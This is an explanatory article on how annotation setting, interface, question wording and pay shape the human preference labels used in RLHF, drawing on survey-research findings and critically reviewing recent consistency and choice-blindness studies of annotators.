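# How annotation setting and interface shape the human judgments used to train AI

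## How preference labels are collected and what a setting effect is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give responses that people are likely to prefer. Chatbot developers apply it late in training, once a model can write fluently. They use it because qualities such as helpfulness or tact are hard to state as a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. RLHF relies on preference labels, which are recorded judgments that one response is better than another, or scores for a single response. The people who give these labels are called annotators. Some are paid, some volunteer, and others are chatbot users who are asked to pick between two answers during a conversation.

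The annotation setting is everything around a judgment except the items being judged and the person judging them. It includes the wording of the question, the layout of the screen, whether and how annotators are paid, and whether a supervisor is checking. The part of the setting that annotators see and click on (screens, questions, answer options, instructions) is called the instrument. Survey researchers have measured for decades how such conditions change people's answers to questionnaires. AI researchers have studied them far less, although preference labels determine which responses are rewarded in training.

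### From a prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, describes the usual sequence. A developer starts with a language model trained on a large body of text and then on example answers written by people. The developer generates two responses to a prompt, and an annotator chooses between them. In one real pair, the prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second response.

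That answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities led the annotator to choose it. Separating their effects requires a large number of comparisons, and it is possible only if the annotators were responding to the answers themselves.

The developer next fits a reward model, a model that gives any response a score. Usually this is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

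P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so annotators should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. A score means nothing on its own because the formula uses only the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would lead to the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5.

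In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximise the average score of its responses minus a penalty, which grows as the model's output moves away from that of the model at the start of this step. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and without it training could exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of improving the answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation, but the labels play the same part in both methods.

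The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the interface, pay or time limits, so every choice counts as evidence about the two responses. If a layout leads annotators to pick longer answers more often, the fitted scores of longer answers go up, just as they would if people valued length.

### Where the labels come from

Professionals do much of the labelling for the best-known models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a developer buys these labels. The developer contracts with a data vendor, and they agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The vendor's workers then deliver labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. The early weeks serve to narrow down the goals and the method, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of those labels. One purchase can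 therefore contain labels collected under several versions of the labelling setup.

Researchers and smaller projects often use crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where registered workers choose tasks from a list. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI assistants handle personal information, describes one such job in unusual detail. Its 599 annotators lived in more than 20 countries and earned £10 an hour. They saw a description of the scenario with two responses side by side, ticked boxes for information that each response leaked or left out, chose a response and wrote an explanation. They then saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses and could revise their labels. The researchers withheld the comparison until then so that it would not anchor the first judgment. Another team could reasonably have shown it at the start or left it out.

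Product users give feedback without instructions or pay, while using the product for their own purposes. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked them to choose one, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures and uses the customer's selection for training. Lambert notes that other companies may use such choices to train their next model or only to compare models. People visit public comparison sites specifically to compare models. The most popular site, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), shows visitors responses from two models and lets them declare a tie.

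Large developers combine these sources. In OpenAI's *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that reward models learn from millions of human judgments and can pick up labelling artifacts. They examined one reward model trained on the preferences of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and another trained on the preferences of experts who know OpenAI's policies well.

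For most commercial models, outsiders cannot find out which of these settings produced the labels. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) grades the public documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on ten questions, from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). Only the early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, from 2022 and 2023, came with detailed answers. Developers who described the work usually explained what form of judgment they collected, but said much less about how they chose and trained annotators. The newest papers, for GPT-5 and Claude 4, do not describe how the companies used human labels, or even whether they used any. Chalkidis suspects commercial secrecy, but also that interest may have shifted towards reasoning or that there was little new to report. The ten questions do not cover pay or time per item, so even a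 perfect grade would have left much of the setting undescribed.

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Some of the feedback now comes from AI models, which developers ask to compare responses according to written principles. Developers then train on the results. There is no good figure for the share of preference labels that AI raters supply, and Lambert calls the balance in the latest models unknown. Indirect evidence suggests that the share is large in places. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an assessment of what AI companies disclose, reports that in its 2024 edition several companies stated that they used no human labour to create training data. According to Llama and Qwen documents in Chalkidis's audit, models generated most of the training data. Both statements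 cover all kinds of training data, so neither gives a figure for preference labels.

Labelling that combines people and AI models makes the distinction between human and AI labels even less clear. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, compared ways of re-labelling pairs that already had human labels. AI models working under human guidance, with access to search, matched the original labels better than people working alone did. The test used the original human labels as the standard, so any effect of the original setting on those labels was also part of the standard.

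### The assumption, and the comparison with surveys

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three assumptions a developer makes when fitting a reward model: each annotator has a preference between the responses, the task captures that preference, and combining the labels of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. The second assumption involves the setting. It requires that the layout, wording and pay either don't affect the labels or are designed well enough that their effect does no harm.

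This assumption is often a fair approximation. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it plausibly holds where one response is clearly better, as in many everyday comparisons. They expect problems with contested or unfamiliar matters, such as whether a reply on a political subject is neutral, because an annotator may form a view on the spot or have none to report. But the case for the assumption rests mainly on plausibility. Lambert describes interface design for preference data as more art than science, since few people have studied how subtle interface changes affect the way people interact with a model.

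D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. It elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, as surveys do, and it also determines which outputs a system will permit or suppress. They concentrate on how developers select and instruct raters, and they find that current practice falls short of established survey standards. One weakness is construct validity, meaning whether a question measures the quality it is meant to measure. Another is that developers do not properly define the population whose preferences they are collecting.

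If labelling resembles answering a survey, decades of experiments on questionnaires become relevant to AI training, at least as a source of hypotheses. It is harder to say how far their results carry over. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) favour the comparison in *Position* but list several differences. A survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and ends when the questions run out, whereas an annotator answers nearly the same question about outside objects until they stop. Pollsters want to know what share of a population holds a view, while developers want patterns that predict labels for unlabelled items. An error that would ruin a poll could therefore be harmless in training if it were unrelated to the content of the responses, but a much smaller error could do damage if it consistently favoured one kind of response.

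Developers intend some changes in labels. An instruction to rank a safe refusal above a helpful but dangerous answer is meant to change how annotators label, while the order of the buttons is not. A difference in labels between two settings therefore does not by itself show that something went wrong, and deciding which setting gives better labels requires other evidence.

### Defining and measuring a setting effect

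A setting effect is the difference in labels that a change of setting causes when items and annotators are comparable. Take a fixed collection of response pairs, a fixed pool of annotators and two settings, S and T. Let p(S) be the share of labels that would favour a chosen kind of response, such as the longer one, if the whole pool worked under S, and let p(T) be the same share under T. The setting effect on the choice of longer responses is then p(S) − p(T).

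Nobody can observe both quantities directly, because an annotator who has judged a pair once does not come to it fresh a second time. Instead, a researcher can recruit annotators, randomly assign each to S or T, and give both groups the same pairs. The groups then differ only by chance in age, politics, skill and other traits, so the gap between their labels estimates the setting effect. Survey researchers call this a split-ballot experiment. Eckman and colleagues describe one in which annotators were randomly assigned to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language on either one screen or two. The two-screen group applied both labels more often.

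Suppose annotators give 1,000 labels under each of two interfaces, and they choose the longer response 58% of the time under one and 52% under the other. The estimated effect of the interface is 6 percentage points. If all the labels are independent, the standard error is the square root of (0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.6 to 10.4 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large, but the true effect could be quite small or rather large.

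But labels are seldom independent. Suppose that 50 people in each group gave 20 labels each, and that some of them generally prefer long answers. If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error rises to about 3.8 points, and the interval includes zero. Adding a modest number of new annotators would help more than collecting ten times as many labels from the same people.

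A gap between averages can also come from different changes in behaviour. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as depending on the item and its difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and situational noise such as a moment of tiredness. These add up on an underlying scale that sets the probability of each answer. The noise varies from one occasion to the next, whereas a shared interface can shift all the labels together, so the model needs a further term for it. A dataset from a single interface cannot reveal this shift, however many annotators it includes.

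The simplest possibility is a constant shift, where the setting adds the same amount to the score difference on every pair. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52% share for the longer response corresponds to a score advantage of 0.08, and a 58% share to one of 0.32. If all pairs were alike, the first interface would add 0.24 to the longer response's advantage. The same shift in scores can change percentages by different amounts. It would raise the longer response's share from 50% to 56% on an evenly split pair, but only from 90% to 92% on a pair where most people already chose it. When people rate single responses, a constant shift can be harmless, because a friendlier screen that raises every score by one point doesn't change the differences between responses.

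A shift may also depend on the item. An interface might make long answers more attractive on medical questions, where readers cannot easily check the content, and less attractive on requests for a quick fact. If it raised the longer response's share by 10 percentage points on half of the pairs and lowered it by 10 on the other half, a researcher who compared only the averages would report no effect, even though the interface had shifted the preferences used to train the reward model on every pair. Finding such effects requires comparing the settings within each type of item, which takes many more labels.

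Finally, a setting can add noise. A tedious screen may lead people to click without reading, which pulls every share towards 50%. In the invented example, the drop from 58% to 52% could occur even if annotators' preference for length stayed the same, if they answered at random three times out of four under the second interface. Pairs where the longer response is unpopular would help to distinguish the explanations. If 30% choose the longer response under the first interface, random clicking would raise that share to 45% under the second, whereas a constant shift against length would lower it to about 25%. Repeating some items would also help, since people who click at random contradict themselves more often.

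### Settings and annotators

Differences between annotators are a separate subject from setting effects, with their own literature. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023), a review of research on labelling, covers annotators in one half and collection strategy in the other. It reports that non-native English speakers marked fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did, and that conservative annotators flagged racist language as toxic less often than others. Results on gender are mixed. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) draws the same distinction in the terms of survey methodology, placing the choice of labellers under representation and the correctness of their labels under measurement.

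In data from real products, the two are often impossible to separate. In the OpenAI comparison, Sodhi and colleagues found that the reward model based on ordinary users favoured concrete, confident answers even when these contained small errors, while the one based on experts put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. The researchers point out that the two groups also judged different prompts and responses. The contrast could therefore reflect who the raters were, what they were shown, or any difference in their working conditions.

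An experiment can run into the same problem if workers choose their own condition. Crowdworkers decide which tasks to accept, usually knowing the pay in advance. If a researcher advertises one labelling job at £6 an hour and an identical job at £12, different people may sign up for each, so a difference in the labels will not show how pay affects judgment. To avoid this, the researcher has to recruit everyone on the same terms and then assign pay rates at random. Even then, the groups may no longer be comparable if more people drop out of one than the other.

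## How people form the judgments they report

Before clicking on a response, an annotator reads the question, draws on what they know, compares the two answers and decides how to report their judgment. A change of setting can affect any of these steps and so alter the label. Survey researchers have studied the same process in people who answer questionnaires, and much of their account applies to labelling.

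### Four steps from question to answer

In *Background Papers*, an early collection on cognitive science and survey methods, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues divide the respondent's task into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, making a judgment and selecting a response. Their example is a question about whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. A respondent may take this to mean the current calendar week plus the one before. They may remember two similar visits as one, or misjudge how long ago a visit took place, since emotionally important events tend to seem more recent. They may also leave out a visit because it embarrasses them.

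Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski developed this account in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller steps in their account. Understanding, for example, includes paying attention to the instructions and linking key terms to concepts, and recall includes filling in missing details.

To see how the steps apply to labelling, suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept a deposit. Response A, which is three sentences long, tells the user to ask in writing for a list of deductions and to go to a small claims court if the landlord doesn't reply. Response B has five paragraphs with headings. It opens with sympathy, explains that the rules vary by place and suggests three organisations to call. The question on the labeller's screen is which response is better.

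The annotator first has to decide what "better" means. It could mean more accurate, more useful to this user or more pleasant to read, and instructions that begin with a page on accuracy will favour the first reading. Recall works differently here than in the doctor question, because most of the material is on the screen. But the annotator still has to draw on what they know about tenancy law and remember response A while reading response B. Showing the responses one after the other makes A harder to remember, and permission to search the web changes what the annotator can find out.

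The annotator then judges which response is better. A is quicker to use and B is kinder, but the texts don't determine how much each quality should count. If the previous question on the screen was about tone, the annotator is likely to give tone more weight. Finally, the annotator has to fit the judgment to the available buttons. If there is no button for a tie, someone who finds the responses equally good must still pick one. An annotator may also prefer A but choose B because they expect a reviewer to favour the more thorough answer.

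A developer who sees only that annotators chose B cannot tell which step produced the choice, though the remedies differ. Clearer instructions would help if annotators misunderstood the question, but not if they wanted to report a tie and the interface had no button for it.

There is little direct evidence that people go through the four steps in sequence, and some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. The model is most useful as a checklist of places where an answer can change. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concludes that the model still leads to useful research but neglects motivation and social influences, which other accounts cover better.

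### Satisficing

The psychologist Jon Krosnick gave the best-known account of motivation in 1991, when he applied the term satisficing to respondents who settle for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. In the weaker form, respondents recall and weigh information carelessly or selectively, while in the stronger form they skip both steps and pick an answer that looks reasonable. Typical shortcuts include taking the first acceptable option, agreeing with whatever statement the question contains, and giving every item in a list the same rating.

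According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase. In the deposit example, the pair is hard to judge because one response is long and the subject is legal. A former housing adviser would be better able to judge it than most people. Motivation could come from interest in the question, from pay or from a sense that the label matters.

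Annotators may especially lack interest, because most of them judge answers to other people's problems. *Satisficing*, an early survey paper, links the behaviour to topics that matter little to the respondent, and its findings suggest that it can badly distort the correlations between answers. That would be a serious problem in preference data, because a reward model learns from correlations between the features of responses and the choices people make. An annotator who picks B because it looks thorough will probably use the same rule on the next pair, and the reward model will then learn to favour length.

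The annotation setting can affect each of the three conditions. Shorter responses make the task less difficult, training and reference material improve annotators' ability, and pay or supervision may increase their motivation. But satisficing concerns only effort, and an annotator can work hard at comparing two responses and still have no settled preference to report.

### Missing opinions and constructed preferences

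Political scientists encountered this problem when they asked the same people the same questions more than once. Philip Converse's 1964 study used interviews with a panel of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. If everyone either held a fixed view or picked a side at random, 13 in 20 would mean that 70% were picking at random. Converse concluded that many respondents had answered without having an opinion, and such answers became known as non-attitudes.

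Converse argued that changes of opinion between interviews did not explain the instability on the question that showed it most clearly, about the government's role in electric power and housing. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes should have accumulated. Christopher Achen reanalysed the data in 1975 and attributed much of the instability to vague questions that measured people's views badly. Unstable answers alone do not show whether people lacked views or were asked vague questions, and the same problem arises with AI ratings.

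Psychologists found a third possibility, which is that people form a preference while answering. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in a classic experiment on gambles, published in 1971. They paired a safe bet with a risky one of about equal average value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, averaging $3.95. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, averaging $3.94. Participants chose between the bets in each pair and, separately, stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

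Many participants chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants (73%) did this every time they chose the safe bet. If people simply looked up how much they valued each bet, choosing and pricing should have ranked the bets in the same order. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, used such reversals to argue that people often build preferences out of whatever considerations the task brings to mind. Annotators switch methods in a similar way when one project asks them to choose between responses and another asks them for scores.

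The reversals were also systematic. Random answers would have produced contradictions in both directions, but the participants mostly erred in one, so collecting more prices would not have made the average price order match the choices. A setting therefore has the most scope to shift labels together when people construct their preferences as they answer. Someone with a firm view will tend to report it under either method, and someone with no view may just add noise, unless the screen offers a cue to follow.

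### Consistency tests on two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to AI feedback. They sort ratings into four categories and propose tests to distinguish them. One test repeats an item later, another changes the wording but keeps the meaning, and a third reverses the order of the responses. A fourth compares a person's answers across items that concern the same value. None of these tests will detect that two annotators interpret a criterion differently if each is consistent, as when one always reads "helpful" as informative and the other always reads it as emotionally supportive.

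Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset collected from 1,500 people in conversation with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants scored responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical responses to identical prompts at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points.

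| Category | Meaning | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference behind the rating | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed from whatever is salient | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, or failure to read the response | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
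| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They would exclude the first kind or give it less weight, interpret the second cautiously, and address the third by fixing the instrument or screening annotators. They would use genuine preferences for training.

The table includes only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so it does not show how common each category is among preference labels. The broader rates of inconsistency are also uncertain. In PRISM, 20% of pairs of very similar items rated by the same person had ratings that differed by 15 points or more. In a robustness check on a far larger pool of PRISM pairs, the figure was 55%.

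Assigning cases to categories also required interpretation. The researchers called a rating a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into that category, largely because of its definition. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

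In some of the 44 cases, both ratings may have come from the same screen. From the second turn of each PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model together, and a model can produce the same text twice. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but their matching rule requires only the same person, prompt, response and model. One of the prompts offers to change the subject during a discussion of slavery, which is unlikely to have come up in identical words in two conversations. If both ratings came from one screen, the gap might reflect careless use of the slider or a feeling that two responses should get different scores, but it would not show that an opinion had changed over time.

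In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts from this set and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning. Across these three pairs, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

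The results varied between pairs in ways the total does not show. On two requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people scored the two more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. On the reactor requests, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. The wording shifted these scores in a common direction, so a larger panel would not have removed the difference. On two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% gave scores more than 30 points apart.

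One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably disagree about the reactor pair, since only one version mentions rapidly increasing reactivity. The test varied the prompts but kept the question, the slider and the pay the same, so it provides evidence that surface wording affects harm ratings, but only indirect evidence about the annotation setting. In a follow-up with just 15 participants, one of two reworded pairs produced a statistically significant difference.

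Inattention could explain much of this more simply. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. But satisficing also predicts variation with content. Annotators get little reward from studying a reply to "Hello" carefully, and they can pass an occasional check while rushing through such items.

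### What changes when inconsistent annotators are removed

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. Both numbers come from PluriHarms, and neither is based on repeated ratings of the same prompt.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random, which the researchers interpret as a weak or absent preference. Most people scored below 1.

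But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who scores every privacy prompt near 80 and every finance prompt near 20 will have a low ratio. Another who distinguishes mild from serious requests within each theme, and gives scores from 10 to 90 in both, will have a ratio near 1 and may be the more careful judge. Li and colleagues built the dataset from prompts at many levels of harm, so anyone who read closely could have made these distinctions.

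The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If a developer dropped the less consistent half, the panel's average would rise by about 6.6 points, half the difference between the two groups.

The flipped labels come from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of their scores were above 50. Compared with draws from the whole panel, the label changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure may come from adding these, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent half alone changed 17 labels, or 11%.

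Even that share is probably higher than an ordinary dataset would show. Li and colleagues deliberately drew 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift can move the majority across the 50-point line. Panels of five would also disagree with one another by chance. Removing a random half of the annotators and comparing the number of flips would show how much of the change the filter produced.

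A more basic problem with treating the shift as a correction is that the filter removes people who, on average, consider the prompts less harmful. The remaining panel is stricter because its membership has changed, not because anyone's opinion has been measured better. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter would not obviously exclude a recognisable group, but it would still exclude a point of view. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

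All 100 annotators in PluriHarms used the same scale and instructions, so differences between their ratings cannot come from differences in either. The scale might have confused some people more than others, but detecting this would require randomly assigning annotators to different versions of it. The paper's strongest evidence shows that a single rating is often a poor predictor of how the same person will rate near-identical content.

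### Choice blindness

If people build preferences as they answer, they might also misreport what they chose and why. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Petter Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained choices they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

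Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the second experiment to human feedback on chatbot responses. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset released by Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. In four trials per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected. The response had no A or B label, and the other response was no longer visible.

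Participants explicitly objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%. These objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the response they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants' justifications suggest that the figure of 91% undetected swaps overstates how often people failed to notice. Wu had AI raters compare each justification with both responses, then checked their classifications. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the participant gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though the other was on the screen. Only 21% gave reasons based on the substituted response, and 35.5% wrote something too vague to classify, such as that the response was good. Overall, 40% of participants showed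 some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who did not object during the task but described it afterwards. Some people may have noticed a mismatch and assumed it was a software fault, or not thought it worth reporting.

Even with that allowance, the experiment shows that annotators monitor their own choices poorly. If a project asks for written explanations, a plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the annotator had that reason when choosing. The stockings experiment also shows that people may be unable to report the influence of a layout, so a developer cannot rule out a setting effect by asking annotators whether the screen affected them.

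The first choice was not necessarily arbitrary, because a person can compare two responses carefully, choose for good reasons and forget the details a moment later, especially after 20 unfamiliar texts. Testing whether the choices were stable would require showing the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work. In ordinary labelling, the software saves the choice before any page could swap it, so the label still records what the person picked.

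The responses in each pair also seem to have been hard to tell apart. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People might notice a swap more easily if one response were plainly wrong.

### Where setting effects should be largest

The assumption that annotators have stable preferences holds best when one response is clearly better. If response B in the deposit example had told the user to break into the landlord's house, few attentive annotators would prefer it under any layout. This is the best argument against drawing sweeping conclusions from research on constructed preferences.

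There is some evidence that people repeat strong preferences between AI responses more consistently than slight ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for this 15-point difference runs from about −7 to 37 points, even assuming the comparisons were independent. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a disagreement, so not all disagreements were reversals.

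A small test in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows a similar contrast for ratings of how alike two responses are. When the responses were identical, annotators gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. When they rated ordinary pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed, they repeated their exact score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question.

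Combined judgments can be much more consistent than individual ones. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves and compared the results. The halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging cancels out individual inconsistencies when they go in different directions. But both halves came from the same interface, so their agreement could not show whether the interface had shifted all the labels.

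One reason to expect such shifts to matter most on close pairs is psychological. Summarising research on attitudes in *Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality*, Roberts (2017) notes that weaker attitudes are less stable and more vulnerable to question design. An annotator who sees little difference between two responses is likewise likely to be more easily swayed by a cue on the screen.

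The other reason is that evenly split pairs would change more than lopsided ones even if the setting shifted scores by the same amount in every pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, a small shift s changes the probability p of choosing a response by about s × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%.

Value-laden pairs need more care, because an even split can mean either that each annotator is undecided or that annotators hold firm, opposing views. Suppose that half the annotators have a 95% chance of choosing a particular response and the other half have a 5% chance, as might happen with an answer about abortion. A shift of 0.5 in the score difference towards that response would raise its overall share of choices from 50% to only about 52%, compared with 62% if every annotator were undecided. Setting effects should therefore be large on value-laden questions that people have not thought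 about, such as whether a chatbot's reply is suitably neutral, and smaller on disputes where they took sides long ago. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by collecting repeated judgments from the same annotators, but not by measuring agreement between annotators.

The expectation also applies only to settings that push people towards one kind of response. A screen that makes people click at random would leave an evenly split pair at 50% and distort the results most for the clearest pairs, where preferences are otherwise most stable.

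## Question wording and answer format

A developer can change a labelling question or its answer format in a few minutes. Survey researchers have tested the effects of such changes since the 1940s. AI researchers have recently begun to collect human labels on the same model responses in more than one format.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment with two logically equivalent questions. A random half of the respondents were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half were asked whether it should forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them.

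Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran more experiments with the two words in the 1970s and reported them in their 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Runestone Academy's *Example 3.1*, a statistics exercise, gives figures from a 1976 experiment on speeches in favour of communism. In it, 161 of 409 people (39%) would forbid the speeches, while 243 of another 432 (56%) would not allow them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated Rugg's comparison in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and found a significant difference in the same direction in 35. They give Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%, probably because they kept people with no opinion in the total.

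The gap does not appear on every topic. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 35% would not allow a speech by an admitted communist and 34% would forbid it. Frankovic considers double-digit differences the exception.

"Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so someone mildly opposed to a speech may be unwilling either to allow it or to forbid it. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, concluded from two experiments that "forbid" and "allow" questions measure the same attitude, but that the verb changes how people express it on the answer scale. If labelling works the same way, rewording would do more harm to yes-or-no labels than to scores, because shifting all the scores equally preserves the differences between them. Suppose annotators on one project say whether a response is acceptable, and annotators on another say whether the developer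 should block it. The first group could label a mildly objectionable response unacceptable and the second could say not to block it, even if both groups thought the same of it.

Asking annotators which response is better may produce a different ranking from asking which is worse. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, earlier experiments found that people give more weight to an option's bad points when deciding what to reject than when deciding what to choose. An annotator comparing a brilliant answer that contains one error with a dull but correct one might therefore pick the brilliant answer when asked which is better and pick it again when asked which is worse.

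Wording can also affect answers in some populations and not others. In 1974, Schuman and Presser found that 65.8% of Americans would let someone make a speech against religion, and that 71.7% would do so when the question mentioned allowing "the freedom to speak". *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The researchers attribute the difference to how much each national culture emphasises freedom. A developer who tests a question on American annotators could therefore misjudge how annotators elsewhere would respond to its wording.

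Asking people whether they agree with a statement can also produce more support for it than asking them to choose among alternatives. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports that 47% of Americans in 1974 agreed that most men were better suited emotionally for politics than most women. Only 33% took that view when the question also offered the options that the sexes were equally suited or that women were better suited. In 1982 the figures were 38% and 24%. The difference may arise because some people tend to agree with statements or because the second version mentioned equality, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. On a labelling screen, "Is this response helpful?" resembles the first version, while a comparison of two responses resembles the second.

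The two versions gave different levels of support, but support fell by about nine points in both between 1974 and 1982. Schuman and Scott conclude that a pollster who kept to either version would have reported much the same trend. A developer might similarly hope that different answer formats would rank models in the same order, even if the absolute numbers differed.

### What each format records

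The formats in common use for AI feedback keep different parts of an annotator's judgment.

| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one response, such as 1 to 7 | How good each response seems, including whether both are poor | Differences smaller than one step |
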